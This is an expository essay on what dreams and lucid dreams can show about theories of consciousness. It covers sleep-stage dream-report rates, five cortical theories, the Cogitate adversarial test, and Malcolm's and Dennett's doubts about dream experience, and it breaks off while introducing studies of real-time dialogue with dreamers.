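# What dreams and lucid dreams can show about theories of consciousness

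## Sleep, dream reports and the main theories of consciousness

Dreams are experiences that people have while they sleep. They can be as vivid as waking life, yet the dreamer lies almost still, takes in little of the surroundings and usually cannot tell anyone about the dream until it is over. After other stretches of sleep, people say that they experienced nothing. Experience therefore seems to come and go in one healthy brain within a single night, which is why sleep interests scientists and philosophers who disagree about what a brain must do to have an experience.

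In *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013) studied seven people who slept in their laboratory. An alarm sounded about 18 times a night, and an interviewer asked over an intercom for the last thing that had been going through the sleeper's mind. One participant, woken at 4.33 a.m. four minutes into a stage of non-REM sleep, reported seeing a Facebook notification that a friend from high school was engaged. All seven participants reported an experience after some awakenings from non-REM sleep and no experience after others. Sometimes participants were sure they had experienced something but could not say what, which is now known as a white dream. The interviewers questioned participants 741 times, sometimes finding them already awake. Participants reported an experience with content 45% of the time, a white dream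 33% of the time and no experience 22% of the time.

### Sleep stages and what EEG records

Researchers tell the stages of sleep apart mainly by electroencephalography (EEG), which records small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the summed activity of a great many neurons, so EEG is good at showing when something happens in the brain but much poorer at showing where. The signal mixes slow and fast rhythms, which analysts separate by frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Power is the strength of the signal within a frequency band. It grows with the square of the wave's height, so a wave twice as tall has four times the power.

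Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017) explain in *The neural correlates of dreaming* that, during sleep, power between 1 and 4 Hz goes with moments when cortical neurons fall silent together. Neurons that keep switching between silence and firing cannot sustain stable interactions between cortical areas. High-frequency power, roughly 20 to 50 Hz, often reflects rapid firing. A patch of cortex with little low-frequency power and much high-frequency power is therefore probably active, whatever the rest of the brain is doing.

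To score a night's sleep, a technician reads the EEG alongside recordings of eye movement and muscle tone and gives each 30-second stretch a single label. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard criteria. A relaxed person with closed eyes shows alpha waves, at 8 to 12 Hz. In N1, the stage of falling asleep, the EEG slows towards theta waves (4 to 7 Hz) and the eyes roll slowly. N2 has sleep spindles, which are brief bursts at 12 to 16 Hz, and large single waves called K-complexes. N3, or deep sleep, has trains of tall delta waves, at 0.5 to 4 Hz. These three stages make up non-REM (NREM) sleep. In REM sleep the EEG is low in amplitude and fast again, the eyes move rapidly and the muscles go slack. N3 occurs mostly early in the night and REM sleep mostly late.

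Sleep-stage labels are coarser than the physiology they describe, so two awakenings "from N2" may come from noticeably different brain states. When Wong and colleagues ran an automatic scoring program on six sets of recordings, it matched the human scorer a little over 72% of the time, about as often as human scorers agree with each other.

### How often each stage yields a dream report

On EEG, REM sleep looks much like being awake, and researchers once thought it was the whole physical basis of dreaming. Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, traces the idea to the 1950s, when a large early study obtained dreams from 80% of REM awakenings and only 7% of NREM awakenings. But in a 1959 study, people who recalled dreams on most nights reported them after 53% of NREM awakenings, against 17% for people who seldom recalled any. The psychologist David Foulkes then replaced the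 question "What were you dreaming?" with one about what had been going through the sleeper's mind, so that thoughts and isolated images counted as well as stories. With that question, up to 70% of NREM awakenings produced a report of some mental content.

Defenders of the older view could reply that such reports were memories of an earlier REM period. That does not easily explain the full dreams that Nir and Tononi (2010) collect in *Dreaming and the brain*, which people reported from the first NREM period of the night, before any REM sleep, and from naps with only NREM sleep. Scarpelli, Alfonsi and colleagues (2022) also point out in *What about dreams?* that people still dream when drugs suppress their REM sleep.

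The table compares the 2013 laboratory study with two larger collections. Wong and colleagues pooled awakenings from many laboratories, and Stucky averaged the results of 69 studies published between 2000 and 2024. Stucky's review includes the 2013 study, so the three sources are not independent confirmations.

| Stage | Content recalled, Siclari and colleagues (2013) | Content recalled, Stucky | Content recalled, Wong and colleagues | White dream, Wong and colleagues | No experience, Wong and colleagues |
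|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 77% | 85% | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| N2 | 42% | 53% | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| N3 | 23% | 51% | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| REM | 82% | 83% | 81% | 2% | 17% |

REM sleep is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dream report. About one in six REM awakenings in the pooled data produces no report, and awakenings from the drowsy first minutes of sleep produce reports at least as reliably as those from REM sleep. The figures for N3 are the least certain, because they range from 23% to 51% and the pooled data contain only 64 awakenings from that stage.

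The type of dream does not clearly distinguish REM sleep from NREM sleep either. REM reports tend to be vivid, emotional and strange, while NREM reports are more often fragmentary and thought-like. But REM reports are also longer, and Scarpelli and colleagues cite several studies in which the qualitative differences disappeared when researchers compared reports of equal length.

These rates vary partly with the procedure. In Stucky's comparison, studies that woke people by calling their names obtained content about 10 percentage points more often than studies that used an alarm or other sound, and studies in people's homes did so about 14 points more often than laboratory studies. The wording of the question made no reliable difference, which counts against the view that Foulkes's new question explains the rise in NREM reports. Stucky infers from the effect of the alarm that some of the people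 who report nothing must have forgotten a dream, because the method of waking comes too late to affect whether they dreamed. The inference is reasonable, although the studies differed in other ways and nobody assigned the methods at random.

### Having an experience and having access to it

While a person is absorbed in a novel, the nerves in their skin keep signalling the touch of their shirt and their brain keeps processing the signals, but they could not say, just then, how the shirt feels. One view is that they feel the shirt faintly all along but make no use of the feeling. Another is that they don't feel it until they turn their attention to it.

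Stating the disagreement requires a distinction between two meanings of "conscious", which the philosopher Ned Block drew in the 1990s. Phenomenal consciousness is having an experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be in that state. Cognitive access to a content means being able to use it in report, reasoning and the control of action. The reader of the novel lacks full access to the feel of the shirt. Whether the reader also lacks the experience is an open question, and asking does not settle it because the question draws attention to the shirt.

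Laboratory studies of waking perception face the same difficulty. Comparing trials on which people report a stimulus with trials on which they do not may reveal the brain activity behind the experience, or only the activity behind the report. Some researchers have therefore replaced spoken reports with indirect signs such as the widening of the pupil. Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues (2026) write in *Illuminating consciousness* that awareness tends to go with activity at the front of the brain when people give reports, and with activity towards the back when they do not. They add that people may still think about what they saw even when they do not have to report it, so removing the report does not completely isolate the experience.

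### Five theories of what makes a state conscious

Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and an analysis of published experiments that found only 7% tested more than one theory. Five theories dominate the discussion of the human cortex. Their proponents present them together in Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, a paper that grew out of a public debate in 2022. All five explain consciousness mainly through the cortex and its connections. The debate did not include rival theories that place the source of experience deeper in the brain.

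In Stanislas Dehaene's account of global neuronal workspace theory, a content is conscious when a brain-wide network broadcasts it. Most processing, however elaborate, takes place in specialised circuits and stays unconscious. Neurons with long connections, spread over prefrontal, parietal and other areas, can select one piece of information, amplify it and make it available to many circuits at once, including those for speech, memory and planning. Activity below a threshold dies away, but once it crosses the threshold the network abruptly "ignites" and holds the content for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. Because the network is shared, it handles one content at a time and others are delayed. A memory can set off ignition without any outside stimulus. Dehaene cites recordings from macaque monkeys that watched for a dot so faint that they often missed it. Neurons in visual cortex responded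 strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot, while prefrontal neurons ignited when the monkeys reported one, even on trials when no dot had appeared. The result fits the theory well, though in an experiment of this design the prefrontal activity could also come from the act of reporting.

Higher-order theories hold that a brain can represent something, such as a red apple, well enough to guide the hand towards it without any experience of it. To experience the apple, the brain must also represent its own state of representing the apple. Stephen Fleming, who presents these theories, stresses how much they differ. On "rich" versions, the higher-order representation carries the whole content of the experience. On "sparse" versions, the first representation supplies the content, and the higher-order one only tracks how reliable it is, so that the system can tell a signal about the world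 from noise. The higher-order state can be automatic and unavailable for report; it need not be a deliberate thought such as "I am seeing an apple". Higher-order theorists have usually looked for it in prefrontal cortex, but Fleming regards the computation as essential and its location as secondary. On these theories, even a widely broadcast content could be unconscious if nothing represented it in the right way.

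Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires much less for consciousness. When an image reaches the eye, a wave of activity sweeps forward through the visual areas, which extract colour, motion and shape within about 100 milliseconds. The sweep may continue to frontal areas that prepare movements. Lamme argues that it is always unconscious, because it also occurs in anaesthetised animals. Higher visual areas then send signals back to lower ones, and this feedback binds the separate features into objects against a background. Lamme thinks this local feedback may already be enough for a visual experience. If it spreads to frontal areas, the person can also attend to the image, remember it and report it. Part of the evidence comes from masking, in which a second image follows the first so quickly that people fail to see the first. Masking disrupts the feedback but spares the forward sweep.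 Dehaene objects that a theory based on sensory cortex does not account for non-sensory experiences, such as suddenly realising that one has made a mistake.

Integrated information theory, associated with Giulio Tononi and presented in the debate by Melanie Boly, works in the opposite direction, from experience to the physical system. Its proponents begin with features they take every experience to have, including being unified and being specific (this experience and no other). They then ask what a physical system must be like to have those features. Their answer is a cause-effect structure, the full pattern of ways in which the system's parts, alone and in combination, constrain one another's past and future states. The structure is unified if splitting the system into separate parts would destroy some of its causal power, and specific if the system's present state picks out particular causes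 and effects from many alternatives. Φ (phi) measures how much of this structure there is. The cerebellum has a vast number of neurons but lacks unity because it is divided into small modules that hardly affect each other. In a generalised seizure, the neurons fire in synchrony, which leaves the system with few distinct states.

Calculating Φ requires the probability of every next state given every present state. A system of *n* on-off units has 2ⁿ states, so ten units require a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and nobody can compute Φ for a brain. Researchers instead use approximations, such as the complexity of the EEG response to a magnetic pulse, but other theories are also compatible with the results. Integrated information theory is the most disputed of the five, and some critics have called it pseudoscience. The theory implies that neurons that are silent but able to fire contribute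 to experience, because it bases experience on causal power rather than activity.

Predictive processing is a general theory of how brains work. The brain carries a model of the world that generates predictions about incoming signals, and the mismatch between prediction and signal, called prediction error, serves to revise the model or to prompt an action that changes the signal. In the simplest case the revision follows a short formula:

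new estimate = expectation + *w* × (input − expectation)

Here *w* is the precision of the input divided by the combined precision of input and expectation, where precision is a measure of reliability. Suppose someone expects a tree to be 10 metres away, their eyes indicate 14, and vision is three times as precise as the expectation. Then *w* is 3/4 and the estimate is 13 metres. Anil Seth, who contributed the account of predictive processing, proposes that the content of an experience is this kind of estimate, the brain's "best guess" about the causes of its signals. Seth acknowledges that predictive processing does not yet include a condition that separates conscious estimates from unconscious ones, and that extending it to the loss of consciousness in sleep and anaesthesia remains a challenge.

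### What each theory sets out to explain

The proponents of the five theories do not accept that some are theories of experience and others theories of access. In the paper that followed the 2022 debate, all of them, including Seth, who could not attend, name experience itself as what they want to explain. In the debate, the defenders of workspace and higher-order theories made clear that they treat reports as a means of studying experience and not as the thing to explain.

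The theories differ more in what their proposed mechanisms are meant to explain. Recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory are about phenomenal consciousness in Block's sense, and both allow for experiences that the subject cannot report. Lamme describes local feedback as "seeing" and its spread to frontal areas as "knowing". Higher-order theories are also meant to explain whether an experience is present, and they separate experience from report, but they make experience depend on a form of self-monitoring. The workspace mechanism explains access. It counts as a theory of experience only on the further assumption, which Dehaene accepts and Lamme rejects, that no experience remains to be explained once global availability has been explained. Predictive processing is meant to explain why experiences have the character they do, more than whether there is an experience at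 all.

These commitments lead the theorists to describe the same facts differently. People who concentrate on one task often fail to notice a visible object (inattentional blindness). According to Mudrik and colleagues, recurrent processing theory implies that they consciously see the object, and integrated information theory implies that they may experience some of its simple features without experiencing it as an object of any kind. On workspace and higher-order theories, they do not consciously see it. Lamme thinks a successful theory may justify rejecting what people believe about their own experience, much as quantum physics justified rejecting common sense about matter. Fleming replies that physicists were never trying to explain common sense about matter, whereas a theory of consciousness that departs too far from how experience seems may no longer be explaining consciousness. Fleming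 has a point, but it is weaker where people have no settled opinion about their own experience, as with the shirt.

The theories also differ in scope, which affects what sleep can contribute. All five are supposed to explain both why a person is conscious at all and why a conscious person is aware of one thing and not another. But in a database of 503 experiments that Mudrik and colleagues consulted, 81% of those on integrated information theory concerned the presence of consciousness. By contrast, 97% of those on recurrent processing theory and more than 70% of those on workspace and higher-order theories concerned awareness of particular contents, usually in people who were awake. The database has no entries for predictive processing.

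## When a finding about dreams can tell theories apart

Researchers cannot observe a global workspace or a higher-order representation directly, so they look for brain activity in a certain place at a certain time. To predict that activity from a theory, they need auxiliary assumptions, such as that the workspace depends on prefrontal cortex or that EEG would detect the activity. If the predicted activity does not appear, the theory or one of these assumptions may be false, and the result alone does not show which.

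Researchers who compare dreaming with sleep without experience must also assume that sleepers who report nothing experienced nothing, although some of them have probably forgotten a dream.

Theorists revise their auxiliary assumptions. As Mudrik and colleagues recount, Lamme first held that feedback had to reach primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first enter the cortex, but later dropped this requirement while keeping the rest of recurrent processing theory. Defenders of higher-order theories can always answer a negative result by suggesting that the higher-order representation was elsewhere in the brain. Such changes can be reasonable, but they mean that a failed prediction may count little against a theory.

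### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose there are only two theories of consciousness. According to theory A, experience needs only the back of the cortex. According to theory B, it also needs a form of self-monitoring, but nobody is sure where in the brain that monitoring happens. Researchers then find that people report dreams from periods of sleep when their prefrontal cortex was almost inactive. All the probabilities that follow are invented.

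Let the finding have a probability of 0.8 if theory A is true and 0.6 if theory B is true. Bayes's rule gives the effect on the odds:

odds of A against B after the finding = odds before × (probability under A ÷ probability under B)

Someone who began with even odds multiplies 1 by 0.8/0.6 and gets odds of 4 to 3, so their confidence in theory A rises from 50% to 57%. Suppose instead that independent evidence had already shown that any such monitoring must take place in prefrontal cortex. The finding would then have a much lower probability if theory B were true, say 0.1. The same calculation gives odds of 8 to 1, and confidence in theory A rises to 89%.

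The 0.6 was a weighted average over two possibilities. Suppose that, if theory B is true, there is a one-in-three chance that the monitoring is prefrontal, which gives the finding a probability of 0.1, and a two-in-three chance that it is elsewhere, which raises the probability to 0.85. Then 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.85 = 0.6. After the finding, a person who still accepts theory B should lower the chance of a prefrontal location from 33% to about 6%. That person has learned a good deal about where the monitoring would have to be, but almost nothing about whether theory B is true.

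Simply assuming that the monitoring is prefrontal would not help. The 8-to-1 odds would then count against theory B combined with that assumption, and a defender of the theory could drop the assumption. A well-known argument against higher-order theories, based on the low activity of dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in REM sleep, depends on this kind of assumption.

### Dreaming as a model system

The Finnish cognitive neuroscientist Antti Revonsuo wants to use dreams for more than testing individual predictions. In 2006 he proposed that dreaming could be a model system for consciousness, as fruit flies are for genetics. Geneticists study fruit flies because flies are convenient to work with and many of the findings carry over to other animals. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming*, Revonsuo describes dreaming as "phenomenality pure and simple",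 because it goes on without outside stimulation or behaviour. On this view waking experience is also a simulation, with a virtual self at the centre of a virtual world, and differs from a dream mainly because the senses keep it in line with the surroundings. The chapter *Dreaming as a model system for consciousness research* (2010) concedes that the dreaming brain is hard to study, but maintains that it preserves every essential feature of consciousness and that no theory can ignore it.

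In *How to integrate dreaming into a general theory of consciousness*, Windt and Noreika (2011) reviewed this and similar proposals and judged them premature. *Alterations in the States and Contents of Consciousness* (Noreika, 2014) explains their reasons in more detail. A model has to resemble its target in the respects that matter, and researchers disagree about what dreaming resembles. Revonsuo likens it to normal waking consciousness, while the psychiatrist Allan Hobson likened it to delirium. Scientists also usually understand a model better than its target, but they know much less about dreaming than about being awake. Dream reports also take more work to collect. A night in the laboratory yields four or five REM dreams, and even rapid awakenings yield only about ten NREM reports in three hours, while an experiment on waking perception can collect hundreds of responses in one hour.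 Windt and Noreika recommend contrastive analysis, in which researchers systematically compare dreaming with waking and other states without assuming that one is a model of another.

Their first two objections are good against the claim that dreams reveal what waking consciousness is like, but much weaker against using dreams to test theories. If a theory includes a requirement for every experience, that requirement has to hold in dreams too, however little dreams resemble waking life. The shortage of data is a problem for both uses of dreams.

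### Three comparisons and what they leave uncontrolled

Researchers wake the same person many times and compare the brain activity before reports of a dream with the activity before reports of no experience. This avoids differences between people. If all the awakenings come from one stage of NREM sleep, it also avoids the many differences between REM and NREM sleep that have nothing to do with dreaming. Memory and the depth of sleep within that stage can still vary, however. A sleeper who is closer to waking may be more likely both to dream and to remember the dream, so a difference in brain activity could reflect the experience, the memory or the approach of waking.

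**People who do or do not report dreams.** These people also differ in memory, sleep habits, interest in dreams and, in neurological patients, whatever else an injury has damaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an analysis by Nemeth, who points out that recalling a dream involves producing, storing and retrieving it. A failure at any of these steps could lead someone to say that they never dream. Patients with brain damage offer one advantage over recordings, because if someone still dreams after losing an area, that area is not necessary for dreams.

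Dreamers have experiences in both lucid and ordinary dreams, but they know they are dreaming only in lucid ones. Comparing the two can therefore help test a theory of what experience requires only if the theory connects experience with self-monitoring. Lucid dreamers also tend to have more control over the dream and better access to memories of waking life, and in the laboratory they have to remember to make the agreed eye movements. Noreika argues that lucidity comes in degrees and that dreamers can, for example, deliberately steer a dream without having realised that they are dreaming.

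Advocates of the five theories have made few explicit predictions about these comparisons, so most entries in the table are inferences from the mechanisms that Mudrik and colleagues describe. "Silent" means that a theory's mechanism implies no definite prediction.

| Theory | Dream or no dream in one sleeper | People who do or do not report dreams | Lucid or ordinary dreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Brain-wide ignition only when there is a dream | Silent on recall; no ignition during sleep in a person who never dreams | Ignition in both; "this is a dream" enters the workspace only in lucid dreams |
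| Higher-order | The brain represents its own sensory states only when there is a dream | Silent on recall; no such representation during sleep in a person who never dreams | Automatic self-monitoring in both; silent on how lucidity arises |
| Recurrent processing | Sufficient feedback in sensory cortex only when there is a dream | Silent on recall; too little feedback during sleep in a person who never dreams | Sufficient feedback in both; silent on how lucidity arises |
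| Integrated information | One large cause-effect structure with a dream, many small ones without | Silent on recall; only small structures during sleep in a person who never dreams | A large structure in both, with some difference because the experiences differ |
| Predictive processing | Silent | Silent | The brain's best guess about its own state changes; silent on where |

The theories don't predict who will remember their dreams, because they aren't theories of dream recall. Comparing people who report dreams with people who don't therefore tests the theories only if other evidence shows that some of those who report no dreams really have none.

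The theories differ more over the comparison within one sleeper, though less sharply than the table suggests. Dehaene objects to treating the workspace as a prefrontal theory, since its neurons are spread over several regions, but he also maintains that the representation of any conscious content must include prefrontal neurons. If a dream's content turned out to have no such representation, workspace theorists would have to abandon that claim or the theory. Recurrent processing theory includes no comparable claim. Lamme accepts that some feedback between neurons surely continues in deep unconsciousness, and that the theory must still specify what kind of feedback, and how much, produces experience. Until it does, finding feedback in dreamless sleep would not refute it.

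Work on prediction and dreams does not fill the gap in the last row. In *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming*, Hobson, Hong and Friston (2014) propose that the brain has an inborn generator of virtual reality, which sensory prediction errors correct during waking but not during dreams. That could help explain why dreams differ so much from reality, but it does not by itself explain why some sleep contains no experience.

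### The Cogitate test of waking vision

One remedy for flexible auxiliary assumptions is to have rival theorists commit to predictions before anyone sees the data, but this has been rare. *Consciousness science* cites an analysis of published experiments, which found that only 35% were designed in advance to test a theory's predictions and that 15% ended up challenging a theory.

The Cogitate Consortium organised the largest attempt so far to tell theories apart, an "adversarial collaboration" between advocates of global neuronal workspace theory and of integrated information theory. Dehaene, Tononi and other advocates agreed with neutral researchers on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan, and *Adversarial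 testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

Neutral teams collected and analysed data from 256 people: 120 lay in an MRI scanner, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded from outside the head, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. All watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw a rare target. To separate the effects of seeing from those of doing the task, the analysts relied heavily on pictures unrelated to the current target.

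The theorists disagreed first about where the brain holds information on what a person sees. Integrated information theory predicts that the back of the cortex holds the most and that prefrontal cortex adds nothing to it, while workspace theory requires the information to be in prefrontal cortex as well. A computer program could tell whether the patients were seeing faces or objects with over 95% accuracy from electrodes at the back of the cortex and about 70% from prefrontal ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the prefrontal signals to the posterior ones did not improve accuracy. The prefrontal signals also did not reveal which way a face was turned, although the patients could plainly see it.

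A second disagreement was about brain activity while a picture stays in view. Advocates of integrated information theory predicted posterior activity that lasts as long as the experience, while advocates of workspace theory predicted a short burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appears and another when it vanishes. Information about whether the picture was a face or an object lasted in posterior cortex, but information about the direction of a face faded after half a second. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. The method was probably sensitive enough to detect them, because it found the pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas, and 123 of the prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared.

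The last prediction concerned communication between brain areas. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony within posterior cortex, and workspace theory predicted brief synchrony between visual and prefrontal areas. The measure agreed in advance supported neither prediction. An alternative measure, which the team explored afterwards, found the brief link to prefrontal cortex. The failure to find sustained posterior synchrony is less conclusive than it sounds, because only 12 electrodes sampled the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex.

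The consortium declined to name a winner. Agreeing on the predictions made it harder for either side to reinterpret a failure afterwards, but the auxiliary assumptions could still be false. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could change their claims about the brain and keep the core of the theory. Other theories also make some of the same predictions. Higher-order theories on which prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience face the same difficulty as workspace theory, and recurrent processing theory also predicts that posterior cortex holds the content of what people see.

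Cogitate's participants were all awake and saw the pictures clearly, so the study tested how the brain maintains particular contents in people who are already conscious. It did not test what separates having an experience from having none, which is better studied in sleep.

### Is there a similar test using sleep?

Advocates of rival theories do not appear to have fixed their predictions for sleep with and without dreams in any adversarial collaboration, finished or announced. Mudrik and colleagues mention two related projects. One tests different higher-order theories against each other, and the other tests how integrated information theory explains the experience of space. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in monkeys and mice, which cannot report dreams.

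*The Dream Catcher experiment* is the nearest equivalent. One team recorded sleepers' brain activity and collected their reports. A second team tried to tell from the recordings alone whether a sleeper had been dreaming, and did no better than chance. A larger study could copy the separation of teams as a safeguard, but this experiment tested whether EEG power reveals dreaming and did not compare theories of consciousness.

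A sleep version of Cogitate would also have far less data per person. Wong and colleagues combined 20 sets of recordings into a database of 2,643 awakenings from 505 people, or about five each. In Cogitate, each person who underwent magnetic brain recording completed 1,440 trials. The advocates would also have to agree on how to count white dreams, and on how many seconds of brain activity before an awakening belong to the experience the sleeper reports.

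## Whether dreams are experiences that happen during sleep

A person who wakes up and describes a dream seems to be remembering an experience they had while asleep. Nobody else witnessed it, and the dreamer's only evidence is the memory. If the memory is misleading and the sleeper experienced nothing, then comparing brain activity in sleep with and without dreams does not test any theory of consciousness. The philosophers Norman Malcolm and Daniel Dennett both questioned whether dreams are experiences during sleep. Malcolm thought it made no sense to speak of experiences in sound sleep, while Dennett thought the claim made sense but might be false.

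### Malcolm on the meaning of "dreaming"

Malcolm's book *Dreaming* came out in 1959, two years after William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman had proposed rapid eye movements as an objective sign that a sleeper is dreaming. As Windt (2013) explains in *Reporting dream experience*, Malcolm followed Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that the meaning of a word depends wholly on the criteria people use to apply it. For "pain", the criteria include what someone does at the time, such as wincing. Nothing a sleeper does is a criterion for "dreaming". People say that someone dreamt because that person tells a dream after waking, and Malcolm concluded that the concept comes from the practice of telling dreams.

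Malcolm thought that being sound asleep was incompatible with being in any state of consciousness. He accepted that people dream while sound asleep, but he thought that someone who is frightened in a dream has not felt fear while asleep, just as someone who climbs a mountain in a dream has not climbed one while asleep. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* describes a further argument of his, about judgement. Malcolm argued that a sleeper could never communicate an experience to anyone while still asleep, so it made no sense to say that a sleeper judges anything, including "I am dreaming".

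No laboratory result could count against Malcolm's position. He held that a sleeper who talks or thrashes about is partly awake, and that researchers who treat eye movements as a sign of dreaming have replaced the old concept with a new one and are studying something else. His critics therefore attacked his account of meaning. Hilary Putnam compared dreaming with multiple sclerosis, which is hard to diagnose from its symptoms. If neurologists found that a virus caused the disease, they could test for the virus and would still be talking about the same disease. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argued that people can justify a claim about someone's mind by how well it fits into a simple and predictive explanation, without any single decisive criterion.

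Thomas Nagel made the objection that matters most for theories of consciousness. Even if Malcolm is right that we cannot correctly apply the word "experience" to a sleeper, that is a fact about the word and leaves open what goes on in the sleeper's mind. David Rosenthal later drew a distinction that helps explain Malcolm's mistake. A creature is conscious when it is awake and responds to its surroundings, while a mental state is conscious when someone experiences it. Sleep removes the first kind of consciousness, but whether it also removes the second is a question of fact that Malcolm's definition of sound sleep cannot settle.

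### Dennett's cassette theory

Dennett agreed that the question was factual, but in the 1976 article *Are Dreams Experiences?* he argued that dream reports cannot answer it. On the ordinary view, the sleeping brain composes a dream, presents it in experience and stores it in memory. Dennett proposed a rival theory in which the brain composes and stores the dream unconsciously, like a recording on a cassette, and the person wakes up seeming to remember having lived through it. On this theory, there is nothing it is like to dream, though there is something it is like "to have dreamed". A person who wakes up could not tell whether they had experienced the dream or only acquired a memory of it.

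Dennett allowed for several versions of the theory. The brain might compose the story during sleep, in the order the dreamer later remembers it, compose it only at the moment of waking, or choose it from a stock of stories prepared earlier. As evidence that the brain composes dreams on waking, he cited dreams that seem to lead up to whatever wakes the sleeper. The nineteenth-century French scholar Alfred Maury had a long dream about the French Revolution that ended at the guillotine, and woke to find the headboard had fallen on his neck. Dennett once dreamt of searching for a neighbour's goat, which finally bleated just as his alarm clock went off. Dennett argued that the dreamers could not have foreseen these endings, so their brains must have made up the earlier scenes afterwards.

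These anecdotes are weaker evidence than they seem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Dennett had set the alarm himself, and that people often wake at their usual time without one. Maury may have sensed that the headboard was loose. An unexpected sound, such as a car backfiring, would make a better test, but the only example of that kind in Dennett's article is invented. Even a genuine case would show only that the brain sometimes makes up a dream on waking.

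Unlike Malcolm, Dennett said what evidence would matter. He thought there would be good reason to count dreams as experiences if the body is paralysed or inactive during dreaming while most of the brain areas that govern waking activity are working, and good reason to deny that they are experiences if not. The evidence is mixed. In REM sleep the muscles are slack and areas involved in vision, movement and emotion are highly active, but Windt notes that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and inferior parietal cortex are comparatively quiet.

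Whether REM sleep passes Dennett's test therefore depends on which brain areas experience requires, and theories of consciousness disagree about this. Someone who believes that experience requires an active dorsolateral prefrontal cortex could conclude that dreams are not experiences, and then the low activity of that area in REM sleep would not count against their belief. To use dreams to test theories, researchers need evidence of experience that does not depend on assumptions about which areas matter.

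### Eye movements and acted-out dreams

If the brain makes up a dream only on waking, the story should have no particular connection with what the body was doing minutes earlier. Dement and Kleitman, and later Howard Roffwarg and colleagues, tested this by comparing the direction of sleepers' eye movements with where the dreamers said they had been looking. Someone who dreamed of watching tennis, for instance, should have moved their eyes mostly from side to side. The early comparisons gave some support for a connection, but *On Moving the Eyes to Flag Lucid Dreaming* cites two later studies in which the two directions agreed only 9% to 32% of the time, below chance.

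*Rapid Eye Movements in Sleep Furnish a Unique Probe Into Consciousness* offers one explanation, which is that people choose most of what they look at automatically, so dreamers may have made many glances that they never noticed and could not report. If so, the method also provides little support for dream experience when the directions happen to agree. Some rapid eye movements surely have nothing to do with watching a dream. *Phasic REM* mentions that they occur in blind people who report no visual dreams, and in an infant born without most of the cerebral hemispheres, a condition called hydranencephaly. But newer recordings have linked the movements to brain events that accompany waking vision, which has revived the idea that the eyes scan dream scenes.

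People with REM sleep behaviour disorder provide better evidence. The paralysis of REM sleep fails in these patients, so they may run or fight off an imaginary attacker in their sleep. When they wake, they often report a dream of doing the same thing. Researchers at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris used the disorder to study eye movements, according to Scientific American's *Night sight*. They could see the patients' actions, so they could tell what a patient was probably dreaming about without relying on memory. Laurène Leclair-Visonneau and colleagues reported in 2010 that when the eyes moved during a goal-directed action, such as moving as if climbing a ladder, the eye movements fitted the action in 90% of cases.

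The patients' brains probably did not invent these stories on waking, because their bodies had already begun to act them out. But the behaviour is consistent with the version of Dennett's theory in which the brain composes the dream during sleep. The brain could compose a fight, move the limbs and eyes to match, and store a memory of it without anyone experiencing the fight. *Evidence that non-dreamers do dream* (2015) also describes patients who behave in this way but never recall a dream, so the behaviour can occur without the memory.

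### Signals from lucid dreamers

Lucid dreamers can remember an instruction from before they fell asleep and decide to carry it out. REM paralysis largely spares the eyes, so when they look left and right in the dream, their real eyes make the same movement, which can be recorded as a signal. Keith Hearne first recorded such signals in 1975 and reported them in a 1978 thesis, and Stephen LaBerge and colleagues at Stanford University published their own recordings in 1981. In *Lucid Dreaming*, LaBerge, Levitan and Dement later analysed 76 signal-verified lucid dreams from 13 people, all in what they judged to be unequivocal REM sleep.

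Dennett had already considered lucid dreams. He suggested that the story in memory may simply include a dreamer who knows that it is a dream, which he called "the literary conceit of a dream within a dream". This reply works against reports given after waking, but less well against a signal that the sleeper made while asleep, in a form agreed with the experimenter beforehand.

LaBerge used the signals to test whether dreamers were doing what they later said they had done. *Psychophysiological Parallelism in Lucid Dreams* (LaBerge, 1983) summarises an experiment in which three lucid dreamers breathed rapidly or held their breath in the dream, and marked the beginning and end with eye movements. They reported doing so nine times, and a judge who looked at the recordings correctly identified which of the two they had done each time. The chance of guessing all nine correctly is 1 in 512. In another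 experiment, dreamers estimated intervals of time and marked them with signals, and their estimates were close to the actual time. Both results are strong evidence against the claim that dreams are created only at the moment of waking.

Defenders of unconscious composition can still reply that the sleepers had memorised a task and that their brains performed it without awareness. This objection has some force because LaBerge's dreamers knew before they fell asleep exactly what they would have to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that judging when ten seconds have passed and then signalling seems to require agency, but this is more an intuition than an argument, since brains time many things without awareness.

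### Asking sleepers questions

A memorised routine cannot include the answer to a question the sleeper has never heard. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Appel and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments by four laboratories, each of which asked dreaming people new questions. The participants had practised how to answer while they were awake, but they did not know which questions they would get.

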